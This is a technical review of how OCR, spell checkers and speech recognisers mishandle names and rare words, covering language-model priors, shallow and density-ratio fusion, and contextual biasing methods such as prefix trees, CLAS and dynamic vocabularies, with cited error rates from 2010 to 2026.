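James Allan and David A. Smith expected names to be harder for OCR than other words when they began a project on names in scanned books at the University of Massachusetts. In *OCRonym* (2010), they compared the output of ABBYY FineReader with hand-made transcriptions of six books. The character error rate for names was higher than the overall rate in three books and lower in the other three. The highest error rate for names was 2.02%, in a book whose overall rate was 3.81%. They attributed this to the fairly simple language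 models in OCR programs, which did little to pull names towards more common words. If so, a stronger language model could improve a transcript overall while making its names worse, though they did not measure this. Six cleanly printed books are a small sample, but the result fits FineReader's performance in the DAISY Consortium's much later test.

Allan and Smith instead corrected each book from its own vocabulary. They grouped similar spellings of five letters or more and replaced each variant with the most frequent spelling in its group if that spelling occurred at least ten times as often. The method assumes that a word is spelled correctly most of the times it appears in a book. It doesn't check the page image, so if a book mentions Michaela thirty times and Michaella twice, the method could change both Michaellas to Michaela.

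### Spelling checkers and real names

A spelling checker applies something like Smith's dictionary rule to typed text, leaving listed words alone and flagging the rest. It may underline a word in red and let the writer decide, but autocorrect changes the word at once. In The Star's *'I Am Not A Typo'* (2024), Cathal Wogan said that phones tend to change his first name to "Cathedral" or "Catholic".

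I Am Not A Typo, a British campaign that began in March 2024, tested baby names against Microsoft Word's British English dictionary. Word flagged 5,492 (41%) of the 13,532 names given to at least three children in England and Wales. Creative Moment's *I Am Not A Typo campaign prompts Microsoft to update English (UK) dictionaries* reports that Word flagged Esmae, a name given to 2,328 girls between 2017 and 2021, but accepted Nigel, given to 36 babies in the same years. The comparison is a little unfair because there are many older Nigels, but it shows how a word list lags behind the names people are given. In Northern Ireland, the campaign found that Word flagged 1,430 of 3,367 names, including more than half of the boys' names, according to The Irish Times' *Popular Irish names deemed typos by ‘harmful’ autocorrect filters* (2024).

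Microsoft's Jayaraman (2024), in *Microsoft's commitment to global inclusion in action*, described additions of Asian names and conceded that no dictionary can capture every name. A year after the campaign began, the share of names it found flagged in England and Wales had risen slightly to 43%, according to BetaNews' *Don't let your child become a victim of autocorrect*. Later in 2025 Microsoft added hundreds of names and improved the pattern-matching that recognises likely names not on its list. When the campaign repeated its test, Word flagged 2%. Microsoft had worked from the same kind of official baby-name data, so the 2% is a good measure of coverage for that data but not for surnames or names given to only one or two children.

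Longer lists also miss more errors. Cambrian News reports that Efa is among the newly accepted Welsh names, and because f and v are next to each other on the keyboard, a slip in typing "Eva" may now go unmarked. In Smith's simulation, too, a larger dictionary protects more correct words but catches fewer errors.

### Neural readers of signs and shopfronts

In the 2010s researchers turned to scene text, the words on signs, shopfronts and packaging in photographs. They trained neural networks on millions of computer-generated word images, usually without a separate dictionary, and accuracy on standard tests rose quickly. In *On Vocabulary Reliance in Scene Text Recognition*, Wan, Zhang and colleagues (2020) sorted the test images by whether the word had appeared in training. They trained four well-known designs on the same 7 million images, with the same network for extracting visual features.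 The four designs correctly read 91.1% to 93.1% of the words that had appeared in training and 68.7% to 76.3% of the others, and the gap for each design was between 15.3 and 22.5 points. Wan and colleagues called this pattern vocabulary reliance.

Unfamiliar words might be harder to read for other reasons, for instance because they contain more digits. To separate this effect from that of unfamiliarity, Wan and colleagues made new training sets that differed only in their text. One used a vocabulary of 3,172 words taken from other test collections, and another used random strings of the same lengths, from which a network could learn letter shapes but no words. They tested the networks on 3,000 fairly clear images, 1,354 with words from the vocabulary and 1,646 with words outside it.

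They also compared three ways of producing the output. An attention decoder writes one letter at a time, looking at part of the image and taking into account the letters already written. Connectionist temporal classification (CTC) labels each vertical slice of the image and then merges repeated labels. A segmentation decoder locates each letter and classifies it separately. The simplest version of each gave these accuracies:

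| Output stage | Training text | Vocabulary words | Other words |
|---|---|---|---|
| Attention | Random strings | 83.2% | 73.3% |
| Attention | Real words | 93.7% | 61.0% |
| CTC | Random strings | 81.8% | 71.5% |
| CTC | Real words | 91.6% | 73.6% |
| Segmentation | Random strings | 84.2% | 73.3% |
| Segmentation | Real words | 92.3% | 78.8% |

After training on random strings, all three decoders had an accuracy gap of about ten points, which must come from the images, since there was no vocabulary to rely on. Training on real words widened the attention decoder's gap to 32.7 points. It read unfamiliar words 12 points less accurately than the same network trained on random strings, so what it had learned about words made it worse at reading new ones. The segmentation decoder read unfamiliar words better after training on real words.

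Training the attention decoder on equal parts random strings and real words raised its accuracy on unfamiliar words to 80.1%. Its average accuracy fell from 85.7% to 81.8% on the five other test collections, which contain only familiar words and many blurred or distorted images. A prior helps most when the image is poor, and the random strings had weakened the prior on those images too.

Wan and colleagues proposed mutual learning, which trains an attention decoder and a segmentation decoder side by side. Each has its usual training objective plus a penalty for disagreeing with the other. For the attention decoder, the quantity to minimise is

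L₁ = Σ D(p₂‖p₁) + its usual loss

Here p₁ and p₂ are the two decoders' probabilities for each character, and D is the Kullback-Leibler divergence, which measures how far one distribution is from another. The penalty discourages the attention decoder from predicting a familiar word when the letter-by-letter reading differs. Trained on real words with this penalty, the attention decoder read 77.6% of unfamiliar words, up from 61.0%, and its gap shrank from 32.7 points to 16.9. Its average on the five other collections stayed at 85.8%. But the gap was still about six points wider than with random strings, and the segmentation decoder on its own had done slightly better on unfamiliar words.

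The attention decoder has no language model weight to lower, because the same parameters encode both letter shapes and words. *Decoupling Visual-Semantic Feature Learning* (2021) attributes vocabulary reliance to this mixture and to the limited set of words in the training images, and separates the two kinds of learning. *Read Like Humans* (Fang, Xie and colleagues, 2021) also makes the language model a distinct part of the network, but does so to strengthen it. The language model can use the letters on both sides of a doubtful one and run repeatedly over its own corrections.

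## End-to-end speech recognition and the prior inside the network, 2014 to 2022

Speech recognition went through the same change as scene text recognition. From 2014 on, researchers trained end-to-end recognisers, single neural networks that turn audio into text without a separate acoustic model, pronunciation lexicon or language model. These networks can spell words that are not on a predefined list, but they also learn in training which words are common, and engineers cannot weaken this prior by lowering an exponent.

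### Spelling without a word list

Graves and Jaitly (2014), in *Towards End-to-End Speech Recognition with Recurrent Neural Networks*, used connectionist temporal classification (CTC) to label audio slice by slice. On *Wall Street Journal* recordings, their network had a word error rate of 27.3% with no prior linguistic information. A list of allowed words lowered this to 21.9%, and a trigram language model lowered it to 8.2%. The network's own prior was evidently weak, and most of the knowledge about words still came from outside the network.

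These networks could output any string of letters, so they also made a different kind of error by producing non-words. *Deep Speech* (2014), which describes a system from Baidu, reports that the network's mistakes without a language model tended to be phonetically plausible misspellings of English words. A reader can spot those more easily than a wrong city name, but there were many of them. *Advancing Connectionist Temporal Classification With Attention Modeling* (2018) cites a Google network of this type that had an error rate of about 50% on voice searches, even after training on 12,500 hours of speech.

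Plain CTC labels each slice without taking into account the labels it gives the others. Chan, Jaitly and colleagues (2015), in *Listen, Attend and Spell*, removed this restriction. Their network has an encoder, the "listener", which turns the audio into a sequence of vectors, and an attention decoder, the "speller". The speller chooses each character from the ones already written and a weighted mix of the listener's vectors:

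P(y|x) = P(y₁|x) × P(y₂|x, y₁) × P(y₃|x, y₁, y₂) × …

Here x is the audio, y is the text (the w of the earlier formulas), and y₁, y₂ and so on are its characters. The speller predicts each character from the ones before it, as a language model does, so it learns a language model while it learns to transcribe. After training on about three million Google voice searches, the network had a word error rate of 14.1% by itself and 10.3% when an external language model rescored its best 32 candidates, compared with 8.0% for a conventional system. Restricting the output to dictionary words made no difference, because the network already spelled real words almost all the time.

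Chan and colleagues give an example of this learned prior. For a request to call "triple a" roadside assistance, the network's four best candidates included "call xxx roadside assistance", although "x" sounds nothing like "a". They suspect that the network's speller had learned to associate "triple" with "xxx", a very common phrase in the training data. The correct "aaa" was still about 48 times more probable, so the prior did not override the audio here. The network could also recognize some rare words reliably. The name "walkerville" occurred once in the training data and the network never missed it in the test, whereas it found only 80% of the instances of "and", which it often wrote as "in". Chan and colleagues conclude that how well the network recognizes a word depends on how distinctive the word sounds as well as on its frequency.

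A network can learn a prior without a decoder. *Deep Speech 2* (2015), which also used CTC, describes its network as having learned "a powerful implicit language model" from millions of utterances. Its developers thought that adding recurrent layers strengthened this implicit model, but an external language model still reduced errors.

Later systems mostly output word pieces instead of single characters. A common word may be one piece, while a rare name such as "Timaeus" might be split into "tim", "ae" and "us". A few thousand pieces can spell any name, so no name was out of vocabulary in the old sense, though rare names were still improbable outputs.

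### A prior without a weight

Bayes' rule still describes what the network outputs:

P(y|x) = P(x|y) × P_internal(y) / P(x)

P_internal(y) is the internal language model, the prior that the network has learned in its weights. Older recognisers computed P(x|y) and P(y) separately, so engineers could raise one of them to a power. An end-to-end network outputs only P(y|x). Raising P(y|x) to a power scales the evidence and the prior together, so the ranking of the candidates does not change.

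Engineers also wanted to add a prior, because they had far more plain text than transcribed speech. The usual method is shallow fusion, which adds the score of an external language model during the search:

score = log P(y|x) + a log P_external(y) + c × (length of y)

The last term serves the same purpose as the old word insertion penalty. Substituting Bayes' rule for P(y|x) shows that the formula multiplies the likelihood P(x|y) by two priors, one learned from the training transcripts and one from the external text. A name that is rare in both is therefore penalized twice.

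McDermott, Sak and Variani (2020), in *A Density Ratio Approach to Language Model Fusion*, proposed dividing the first prior out. Suppose a network learned from YouTube videos and now has to transcribe voice searches. Rearranging Bayes' rule for YouTube gives the evidence:

P(x|y) = P_YouTube(y|x) × P_YouTube(x) / P_YouTube(y)

If a given sentence sounds much the same in both settings, this P(x|y) also holds for voice search, and multiplying it by the prior for voice search gives the probability that the engineers want:

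P_search(y|x) ∝ P_YouTube(y|x) × P_search(y) / P_YouTube(y)

Here ∝ means "is proportional to", since the factors that depend only on the audio are the same for every candidate. Taking logarithms and adding weights gives the general form:

score = log P(y|x) + a log P_external(y) − b log P_internal(y)

The method is named after the ratio of the two priors. McDermott and colleagues estimated the internal prior by training an ordinary language model on the recogniser's training transcripts.

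Smith and Smyth show what the subtraction does. Suppose a network has learned the phone line's prior of 100 to 1 for Smith and gives a similar recording the same odds, 5 to 1 for Smith. This time the recording comes from a clinic in a town where Smiths outnumber Smyths by only 2 to 1, and an external model trained on the clinic's letters has learned this ratio. With a and b both set to 1, the odds are:

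| Method | Odds |
|---|---|
| Network alone | 5 to 1 for Smith |
| Shallow fusion | 5 × 2 = 10 to 1 for Smith |
| Fusion with subtraction | 5 × 2 / 100, or 10 to 1 for Smyth |

Shallow fusion makes the result worse, even though its external model is accurate. Subtracting the network's own prior gives the same result as Bayes' rule for the clinic, where the evidence favors Smyth 20 to 1 and the prior favors Smith 2 to 1.

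However, engineers tune the weights and usually choose values well below 1. When McDermott and colleagues used one weight for both models, 0.5 worked best. With that setting, Smyth still scores higher, but only by 1.4 to 1.

### Estimating the internal model

A separate language model trained on the same transcripts only approximates the prior the network has learned. In *Internal Language Model Estimation for Domain-Adaptive End-to-End Speech Recognition*, Meng, Parthasarathy and colleagues (2020) estimated that prior from the network itself. Computing it exactly would require averaging the network's output over all possible audio, which is infeasible, so they approximated it by removing the audio's contribution to the output.

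They did this for two designs, the transducer and the attention decoder. A transducer turns the audio into one vector and the text so far into another, adds the two, and computes the probability of the next word piece from the sum. Setting the audio vector to zero leaves a network that predicts the next piece from the text alone. The transducer can also output a "blank", meaning that no new piece starts yet, so they dropped that option and rescaled the other probabilities to add up to 1. In the attention decoder, they set the mix of encoder vectors to zero. According to *Internal Language Model Training for Domain-Adaptive End-to-End Speech Recognition* (2021), this shortcut is accurate when the output of the layers after the sum is roughly the audio vector's effect plus the text vector's effect.

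The table gives word error rates for recognisers tested on speech from a different domain. McDermott and colleagues tested a YouTube recogniser on voice searches, and Meng and colleagues tested recognisers trained on Microsoft's own data on the clearer recordings in LibriSpeech, a collection of audiobook readings.

| Method | Voice search, transducer | Audiobooks, transducer | Audiobooks, attention decoder |
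|---|---|---|---|
| No external model | 17.5% | 8.97% | 8.61% |
| Shallow fusion | 14.5% | 7.53% | 5.33% |
| Density ratio | 12.5% | 6.74% | 5.09% |
| Internal model estimation | not tested | 6.36% | 4.87% |

Subtraction helped in every case. The gains were smaller when the test material resembled the training data. On dictation, for example, the transducer's error rate fell from 16.16% to 15.77% with shallow fusion and to 14.70% with internal model estimation.

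In the voice search test, substitutions fell from 9.6% of words to 5.8% with shallow fusion and 5.7% with the density ratio. Nearly all of the density ratio's advantage over shallow fusion came from fewer missing or extra words. Replacing a rare name with a common one is a substitution, so this test offers little evidence that the density ratio corrects such errors more often than shallow fusion does.

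Real recordings from the new domain were also effective. Ten hours of transcribed voice searches lowered the YouTube recogniser's error rate to 12.5% without any language model, matching what the density ratio had achieved with text alone. Adding the density ratio lowered the rate further, to 10.1%. With 21,000 hours of voice searches, the density ratio lowered it only from 7.8% to 7.4%.

Meng and colleagues also measured how good the internal models were, using perplexity, roughly the number of equally likely pieces a model chooses among at each step. An ordinary language model trained on the same transcripts had a perplexity of 30, while the transducer's internal model had 99 and the attention decoder's had 797, out of about 4,000 possible pieces. The transducer has therefore learned a real but fairly crude language model, which supports a guess by McDermott and colleagues about why the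 weights have to be small. The attention decoder's figure is harder to interpret because Meng and colleagues think the decoder needs the encoder's help to model language at all. If so, part of the prior is in the encoder, and zeroing the audio removes that part along with the acoustic evidence.

For the transducer on audiobooks, the best weights were 0.30 for the external model and 0.14 for the internal one. In the clinic example, those weights give odds of about 3 to 1 for Smith, so a system tuned for the fewest total errors could still transcribe Smyth as Smith.

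Subtraction also takes more computation. *Merging the Knowledge of LLMs for Automatic Speech Recognition* (2026) notes that fusion runs the external model at every step of the search, and that the density ratio method runs a second model as well. In *Residual Language Model for End-to-end Speech Recognition* (2022), Tsunoo, Kashiwagi and colleagues trained a single language model to output the combined effect of adding the external score and subtracting the internal one. This model did better than internal model estimation in most of their tests.

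### Rewarding a list of names

Even with an old prior removed, a recogniser still needs information about which rare names to expect. Contextual biasing uses a list, such as a phone's contacts, and raises the probability of the words on it. Older recognisers could do this by rescoring their saved candidates, but Zhao, Sainath and colleagues (2019), in *Shallow-Fusion End-to-End Contextual Biasing*, explain that end-to-end models keep few candidates during the search and do poorly on proper nouns. The search has often dropped a rare name before it is complete.

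So the reward has to come early, while the recogniser is still spelling the name. The usual way to organise this is a prefix tree, in which phrases that begin alike share a path until they diverge. Suppose the list contains "Timaeus" (tim, ae, us) and "Timon" (tim, on), and each matching piece earns a bonus of 1:

1. A candidate transcript that adds the piece "tim" enters the tree and gains 1.
2. If the next piece is "ae" or "on", the candidate is still on a path and gains another 1.
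3. If the next piece is "ber", the candidate is spelling "timber". It has left the tree, so the recogniser takes back the 1 it had awarded.
4. If the candidate reaches the end of a path, as with "tim", "ae", "us", it keeps the full bonus of 3.

If the scores are natural logarithms, a bonus of 3 multiplies the odds for "Timaeus" by about 20. "Timber" ends with the same score it would have had without the list.

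In *Deep context*, Pundak, Sainath and colleagues (2018) used spoken requests for songs to compare ways of timing the bonus for listed words. Without a list, their recogniser had a word error rate of 20.9%. The rate fell to 19% when the bonus came at the end of each listed word, to 16.5% when it came at the beginning, and to 9.4% when it was spread over every piece of the word, with a deduction for abandoned words.

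### Attention over the list

The bonus is a fixed number that someone has to tune, and it doesn't depend on how well the audio matches the phrase. Pundak and colleagues therefore built the list into the network in a system called Contextual Listen, Attend and Spell (CLAS). A small extra network encodes each listed phrase as one vector. At every output step, the decoder computes attention weights over these vectors, based on its output and the audio processed so far, and uses the weights to mix them. It predicts the next character from this mix and the usual mix of audio vectors. The decoder can put its weight on an additional "no bias" vector when no phrase fits.

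During training, Pundak and colleagues made the lists from the transcripts. For each batch of recordings, they picked random phrases of one to four words from about half of the transcripts. Wherever a picked phrase occurred in a transcript, they inserted a special marker after it. The network can predict that marker correctly only by consulting the list, so it has to learn to use the list. In actual use, the phrases on the list can be entirely new.

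They tested CLAS on computer-generated speech with added noise. The figures are word error rates:

| Request | Average phrases on list | Empty list | Bonus per piece | CLAS |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Play a song | 303 | 18.7% | 9.4% | 6.9% |
| Call a contact | 75 | 28.0% | 17.7% | 7.9% |
| Talk to a chatbot | 3,255 | 10.8% | 5.2% | 14.0% |

CLAS was much better on contacts, but on the chatbots it was worse than using no list at all. Its training lists had averaged only 17 entries. With thousands of phrases, the mix of vectors can be unlike anything in training, and similar phrases such as "talking pal" and "talkative ai" have similar vectors. Pundak and colleagues fixed this by enabling each phrase only after the recogniser had written its opening words, which cut the number of competing phrases from 3,255 to at most 225. The error rate fell to 7.4%, and to 5.6% with the bonus added, about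 what the bonus had achieved alone.

*Deep CLAS* (2024) also criticises the design because the decoder receives the phrase information but may not use it. A test by Selvakumar, Tseng and colleagues in *Peeking Into the Future for Contextual Biasing* (2025) supports this. They trained their own version of CLAS on LibriSpeech, and on the clearer recordings its error rate on names was 15.56% both with a list of 100 entries and with no list. The original CLAS was trained on 33 million utterances, far more than LibriSpeech contains, which may explain why it had learned to use its lists.

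### Over-biasing and how to measure it

*No Detectable Change in Side-Level WER from Prompt-Level Context* (2026) defines over-biasing as the insertion of listed items that are absent from the audio. A recogniser with "Timon" on its list might write "call Timon" for "call Simon". The list acts as a prior, so this is also a prior override, but here the wrong word is often the rarer one.

A biasing list corrects some names but introduces errors in ordinary words, and an overall word error rate combines the two effects. Researchers therefore report a biased word error rate (B-WER) for the words on the list and an unbiased word error rate (U-WER) for all the others. A good method lowers B-WER without raising U-WER.

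Most papers report both on a LibriSpeech benchmark from *Contextualized Streaming End-to-End Speech Recognition* (Le, Jain and colleagues, 2021). The 5,000 most frequent words in the training data, which make up 90% of the running text, count as common, and the other 209,200 count as rare. For each test recording, the recogniser receives a list of all the rare words the reader says, plus random rare words as distractors, usually up to 1,000. The clearer test set has 52,576 words, of which 11% are rare.

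Huang and Wang (2025), in *A Neural Model for Contextual Biasing Score Learning and Filtering*, report a U-WER of 1.7% and a B-WER of 11.1% on that set for their recogniser without a list. The rare words were thus responsible for about 45% of all its errors. They also varied the bonus per piece, with 1,000 distractors on the list. These are their results on a development set of harder recordings:

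| Bonus per piece | B-WER | U-WER | Overall WER |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 19.1% | 4.8% | 6.2% |
| 3 | 9.8% | 4.7% | 5.2% |
| 5 | 6.9% | 4.8% | 5.0% |
| 6 | 6.0% | 5.2% | 5.3% |
| 7 | 5.4% | 5.6% | 5.6% |

Up to a bonus of 5, the list does not increase errors on the other words. Above that, over-biasing sets in, and because nine words in ten are common, a small rise in U-WER outweighs a larger fall in B-WER. The best bonus for this recogniser may not suit another, since it depends on how the two kinds of score compare.

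One defence is to limit where the bonus applies. Thorbecke and colleagues (2025) describe how Zhao and colleagues used common opening words such as "call" and "text" to avoid irrelevant biasing. This protects ordinary sentences but doesn't help a caller who asks for Simon.

Longer biasing lists weaken the effect. Without a list, the recogniser that Le and colleagues used had a B-WER of 14.1% on the clearer recordings and 30.6% on the harder ones. In Huang and Wang's comparison, prefix-tree biasing lowered these rates to 7.4% and 17.7% with 100 distractors, but only to 8.5% and 20.5% with 1,000.

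### Results in 2025

Huang and Wang contribute a filter that runs before the search begins. A small decoder reads the audio and scores every phrase on the list, and the recogniser keeps only the phrases that score about as well as an empty phrase. The same scores then set the bonus. From a list of 2,000 distractors and a few real phrases, the filter keeps less than 1%. Without the filter, a well-tuned fixed bonus of 5 gives nearly the same error rates, so the filter's main benefit is speed.

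Liu, Peng and Chng (2025), in *Zero-shot Context Biasing with Trie-based Decoding using Synthetic Multi-Pronunciation*, added a prefix tree of listed words to OpenAI's Whisper large-v3 without retraining it. A bonus of 1 for each correct piece lowered B-WER on the clearer recordings from 9.86% to 6.11%. They then had speech synthesisers pronounce the listed words, ran the recordings through Whisper, and added its misspellings to the tree as alternative routes to the right word, which lowered B-WER to 5.66%. The misspellings helped only because they kept those with at least three syllables and the same number of syllables as the original. In an earlier test without this filter, U-WER rose from 1.9% to 21%. A short misspelling is likely to be a common word, and the system then replaces every occurrence of that word with the listed name. The gain from the misspellings is somewhat optimistic,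 since Liu and colleagues synthesised only the words they already knew Whisper would get wrong.

Selvakumar and colleagues address a weakness of spelling names piece by piece. When "tim" competes with other pieces, a normal decoder has no estimate of whether "ae" and "us" will follow. They trained an attention decoder to predict the next four pieces at once. A small network scores "Timaeus" by combining the first prediction's score for "tim", the second's for "ae" and the third's for "us". The decoder then chooses between writing an ordinary piece and writing a whole listed name in one step. The scores of ordinary pieces shrink as the probability of a name grows, and if no name is probable enough, the system ignores the list.

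The method helped only when it looked more than one piece ahead. With a list of 200 entries, using only the next piece gave an error rate on names of 17.7%, no better than the plain recogniser's 17.5%. Using two pieces lowered the rate to 15.9%, and using four lowered it to 11.2%. Giving listed names more weight reduced it further, to 9.0%. The method considers only the first four pieces of a name. This covers 87% of the names in the test, but longer names that share their first four pieces get the same score.

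The results for the three methods, on the clearer and the harder test recordings, are:

| Method | Distractors or list size | B-WER, clearer | B-WER, harder | U-WER, clearer | U-WER, harder |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Huang and Wang | 1,000 | 11.1% → 4.6% | 23.3% → 9.3% | 1.7% → 1.7% | 4.3% → 4.3% |
| Liu and colleagues | 1,000 | 9.9% → 5.7% | 17.6% → 9.9% | 1.9% → 1.9% | 3.4% → 3.1% |
| Selvakumar and colleagues | 500 | 17.5% → 9.3% | 32.3% → 17.6% | 2.3% → 2.1% | 5.1% → 5.2% |

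Each method roughly halves B-WER with little or no increase in errors on other words. Selvakumar and colleagues count only named entities in their B-WER, while the others count every word outside the 5,000 most common, including many ordinary ones. This probably explains much of the difference in the starting figures and suggests that the standard benchmark understates how often recognisers get names wrong.

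Real lists also help less than the benchmark's because they often lack the name being spoken. In *How to Recognize New Words* (2026), adding up to 250 distractors raised one biasing model's B-WER by at most 2% in relative terms when the correct word was on the list, and by up to 17% when it was not.

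## Names and rare words in large speech models, 2022 to 2026

Like Listen, Attend and Spell, OpenAI's Whisper (2022) uses an attention decoder. It was trained on 680,000 hours of transcribed recordings. *Do LLM Decoders Listen Fairly?* (2026) sorts recognisers into three generations by where their language model comes from. The oldest, represented by wav2vec 2.0, turns audio into letters without a decoder or language model. Whisper's decoder learns a language model from its training transcripts. Speech LLMs, the newest generation, pass encoded audio to a large language model already trained on a vast amount of plain text.

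Even the oldest kind of network can learn a prior, as Deep Speech 2 did. *wav2vec 2.0* (2020) compares networks trained on different amounts of transcribed English. Given "I'm mister Christopher from London", the network trained on ten minutes wrote "Crestifer frome Lunden", and the one trained on 100 hours got the sentence right. For the Italian sentence "il popolo e una bestia", ten minutes of training data gave "ilpopular onabestia" and 960 hours gave "you'll pop a lawye on a baistye". The extra training data improved the English transcription but pulled the Italian towards English words.

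Whisper also learned to tidy speech from its training text, which came from the internet and included subtitles. *Does Whisper understand Swiss German?* (2024) attributes a peculiarity in Whisper's output to these subtitles. Subtitlers write for readers, so they leave out "um", correct the grammar and finish broken-off words. Suppose they write "they were" 80% of the time when speakers say "they was". A network trained to predict the subtitles will then put about 80% of its probability on "they were", even if the recording is perfectly clear. A better microphone would help with a name like Smyth, but it wouldn't help here, because the network has learned that people usually write this sound as "they were".

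Speech recognisers differ in which fillers and repetitions they remove. *Automatic Speech Recognition for Non-Native English* (2025) compares two transcripts of a story told by one learner of English. The commercial service AssemblyAI kept 14 fillers such as "um" and no repetitions, while Whisper kept two fillers and three repetitions. Changes like these matter most when the recording is meant to show the speaker's mistakes. In *Transcribing Children's Speech* (2026), a Dutch child reading aloud said "zoort" for "soort" ("kind"), and the recogniser wrote "soort". It also completed the word "blazen" where the recording broke off. A teacher using these transcripts to check the children's reading would have missed both.

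Speech LLMs have a much larger source of priors, and users can adjust these priors with a text prompt. Given cues such as "Pacific Rim", a speech LLM can favour "Far East" over the similar-sounding "forest". But more language modelling doesn't always help. *Listen to the Latents* (2026) reports that adding an outside language model's scores directly to those of a speech LLM raised the word error rate from 6.36% to 9.11%, because the outside model often introduced words that nobody had said.

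### Adding a name to the vocabulary

Prefix-tree biasing rewards a listed name as the recogniser spells it. A dynamic vocabulary removes the spelling. Sudo, Fujita and colleagues (2025), in *OWSM-Biasing*, added one to OWSM, an open model in the style of Whisper. OWSM normally writes "alligator" as four pieces: "all", "ig", "at" and "or". With a dynamic vocabulary, the whole word becomes one extra piece for as long as it is on the user's list. The method works like this:

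1. A small encoder turns each listed word into a vector v, computed from its spelling.
2. At each step, the decoder produces a vector u from the audio and the text so far, and scores the ordinary pieces as usual.
3. Each listed word gets the score (Au · Bv) / √d, where A and B are learned matrices and d is a constant set by the size of the vectors.
4. The system converts all the scores, for ordinary pieces and listed words together, into one set of probabilities.
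5. If a listed word wins, the system writes it whole and uses its vector when predicting what comes next.

The model now has to choose the name correctly in one step instead of four consecutive steps. In one test recording, the original OWSM produced only "allicator".

Sudo and colleagues kept OWSM's own parameters fixed and trained only the parts they added, using a 100-hour portion of LibriSpeech. On the harder test recordings, with 100 words on the list, the error rate on listed words (B-WER) fell from 32.2% to 11.5% and the overall rate from 9.5% to 7.9%. Retraining all of OWSM on the same data raised the overall rate to 11.5%, because the model lost some of what it had learned from its much larger original training set. Longer lists weakened the effect, as they do with prefix trees. With 2,000 words, B-WER was 16.7%.

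Putting the words in the prompt of the small version of OWSM lowered B-WER on the harder recordings only to 30.4% and raised the overall error rate to 12.5%. With a version about 15 times larger, prompting lowered B-WER from 21.1% to 15.4%, but the dynamic vocabulary lowered it to 6.5%.

### Lists against prompts

Newer speech LLMs are trained to use words from the prompt, so they should do better. *How to Recognize New Words*, by Christian Huber and Alexander Waibel, compares three of them (Qwen3-ASR, Qwen3-Omni and VibeVoice-ASR) with two biasing methods built on Whisper large-v2. One uses a dynamic vocabulary. The other adds an attention layer at several points in the decoder, which first picks the most relevant word on the list, or none, and then reads its spelling.

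The recordings came from company earnings calls (Earnings-21), audiobooks (LibriSpeech) and YouTube videos (Yodas), and each contained at least one rare word. In Yodas, a rare word was one that occurred at least four times but in only one video, which gave 1,360 words in 47.8 hours of audio. For each recording, the systems received a list of its own rare words, with up to 250 others from the same test set as distractors. These are the error rates on the rare words in Yodas:

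| System | No list | Correct words only | Plus 250 distractors | Plus 250 distractors, list filtered |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Whisper, attention over the list | 48.07% | 16.90% | 17.23% | not tested |
| Whisper, dynamic vocabulary | 48.07% | 5.73% | 6.69% | not tested |
| Qwen3-ASR | 56.80% | 24.52% | 48.32% | 25.72% |
| Qwen3-Omni | 51.57% | 5.08% | 26.98% | 8.71% |
| VibeVoice-ASR | 60.19% | 4.17% | 27.92% | 8.71% |

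Without a list, Whisper got almost half of the rare words wrong but only 4.95% of the others. Rare words make up about 2% of the text, so correcting most of them lowered the overall error rate only from 5.79% to 4.86%.

The 6.69% figure is the most informative in the table. A list that contains only the right word almost reveals the answer, but a list with 250 distractors gives little indication of which word to expect. The dynamic vocabulary still got the rare word right more than nine times in ten, so the recordings must usually have contained enough evidence to identify it. Whisper lacked the spelling, or a reason to consider it likely. However, the distractors were random, and picking "Smyth" from a list that also contains "Smith" would be harder.

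Qwen3-Omni did slightly better than the dynamic vocabulary when its prompt contained only the right words, but its error rate was five times higher with 250 distractors. Speech LLMs read the list as ordinary text, and all three did better when the spoken word was near the start of the prompt. The order makes no difference to the two biasing methods on Whisper. Huber and Waibel sorted every list alphabetically for a fair comparison, but in practice users could put the names they most expect first.

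Another remedy is to shorten the list. Huber and Waibel asked Qwen3-Omni whether each listed word occurred in each recording and kept only the words it said were there. Depending on the test set, this kept between 93.8% and 98.8% of the words that were present and left an average of one to four words per recording. With 250 distractors, filtering cut Qwen3-Omni's error rate on Yodas from 26.98% to 8.71%. With no distractors, it raised the rate from 5.08% to 8.61%, since it sometimes removed the right word. It also requires many queries, about 1.6 million to check 251 words against each of the 6,363 Yodas recordings.

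The dynamic vocabulary has a weakness too, because it can insert listed words that nobody said. On the earnings calls, a list of the right words cut Whisper's error rate on rare words from 18.73% to 9.79%, but a list of 250 distractors and none of the right words raised it to 28.98%, mostly through such insertions. The attention method's error rate was only 21.99% in the same test, so it may suit users whose lists are often incomplete. It probably did poorly on Yodas because it was trained on short clips and Yodas recordings are longer.

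A stronger language model did not reliably help with rare words. Without a list, all three speech LLMs did worse than Whisper on the earnings calls and on Yodas, for both rare words and the rest. On the clearer LibriSpeech recordings, Qwen3-Omni's error rate on rare words was 11.72%, about half of Whisper's 23.33%. One possible reason is that LibriSpeech consists of readings from public-domain books, which were probably in Qwen3-Omni's training data, so its prior would fit the material unusually well.

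### When the sound does not give the spelling

A biasing list works by matching a word's spelling to the sound, so it can fail if the two don't match. *Context Biasing for Pronunciation-Orthography Mismatch in Automatic Speech Recognition* (Huber and Waibel, 2025) gives the example of *Lottia*, a genus of sea snails. The paper's biasing model transcribed the name as "Lodea" in one recording and "Latia" in another, even though "Lottia" was on its list.

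Their remedy uses corrections from the user. Once someone has changed "Lodea" to "Lottia", the system adds the vector for "Lodea" to its list and writes "Lottia" whenever that vector matches the sound better than the alternatives. This can also fix other errors for the same name, such as "Latia", which a search-and-replace for "Lodea" would miss.

They tested this on 94 words that the model had got wrong in at least two recordings even with the right word on the list, so its error rate on them started high, at 82.8%. With one correction per word, taken from a different recording, search-and-replace lowered the rate to 46.2%, the new method lowered it to 30.6%, and using both lowered it to 24.5%. The error rate on other words hardly changed. The corrections have to come from people, because generating them automatically didn't help. Corrections are also risky if the wrong word is a common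 one. The model once wrote "PayPal" for a framework called PIPOW, and correcting "PayPal" to "PIPOW" could cause every later mention of PayPal to be transcribed wrongly.

*Contextual Biasing for ASR in Speech LLM with Common Word Cues* (2026) gives a speech LLM pronunciation hints by pairing each word listed in its prompt with common words that have similar vowels. The results suggest that these hints help, but distractors may get similar hints too.

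Some names have several spellings that sound the same. According to Language Log's *Name-transcription slop*, YouTube's automatic captions for a radio programme misspelled staff member Candice Wang's first name as "Candace". If the two spellings sound identical, the model can choose between them only from its prior, so a staff list would help but better audio wouldn't. A name can't be listed if nobody knows its spelling in advance, and *Learning New Words from Unlabeled Test Data in Automatic Speech Recognition* (2026) notes that biasing methods are less effective in that case.

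### Street and place names

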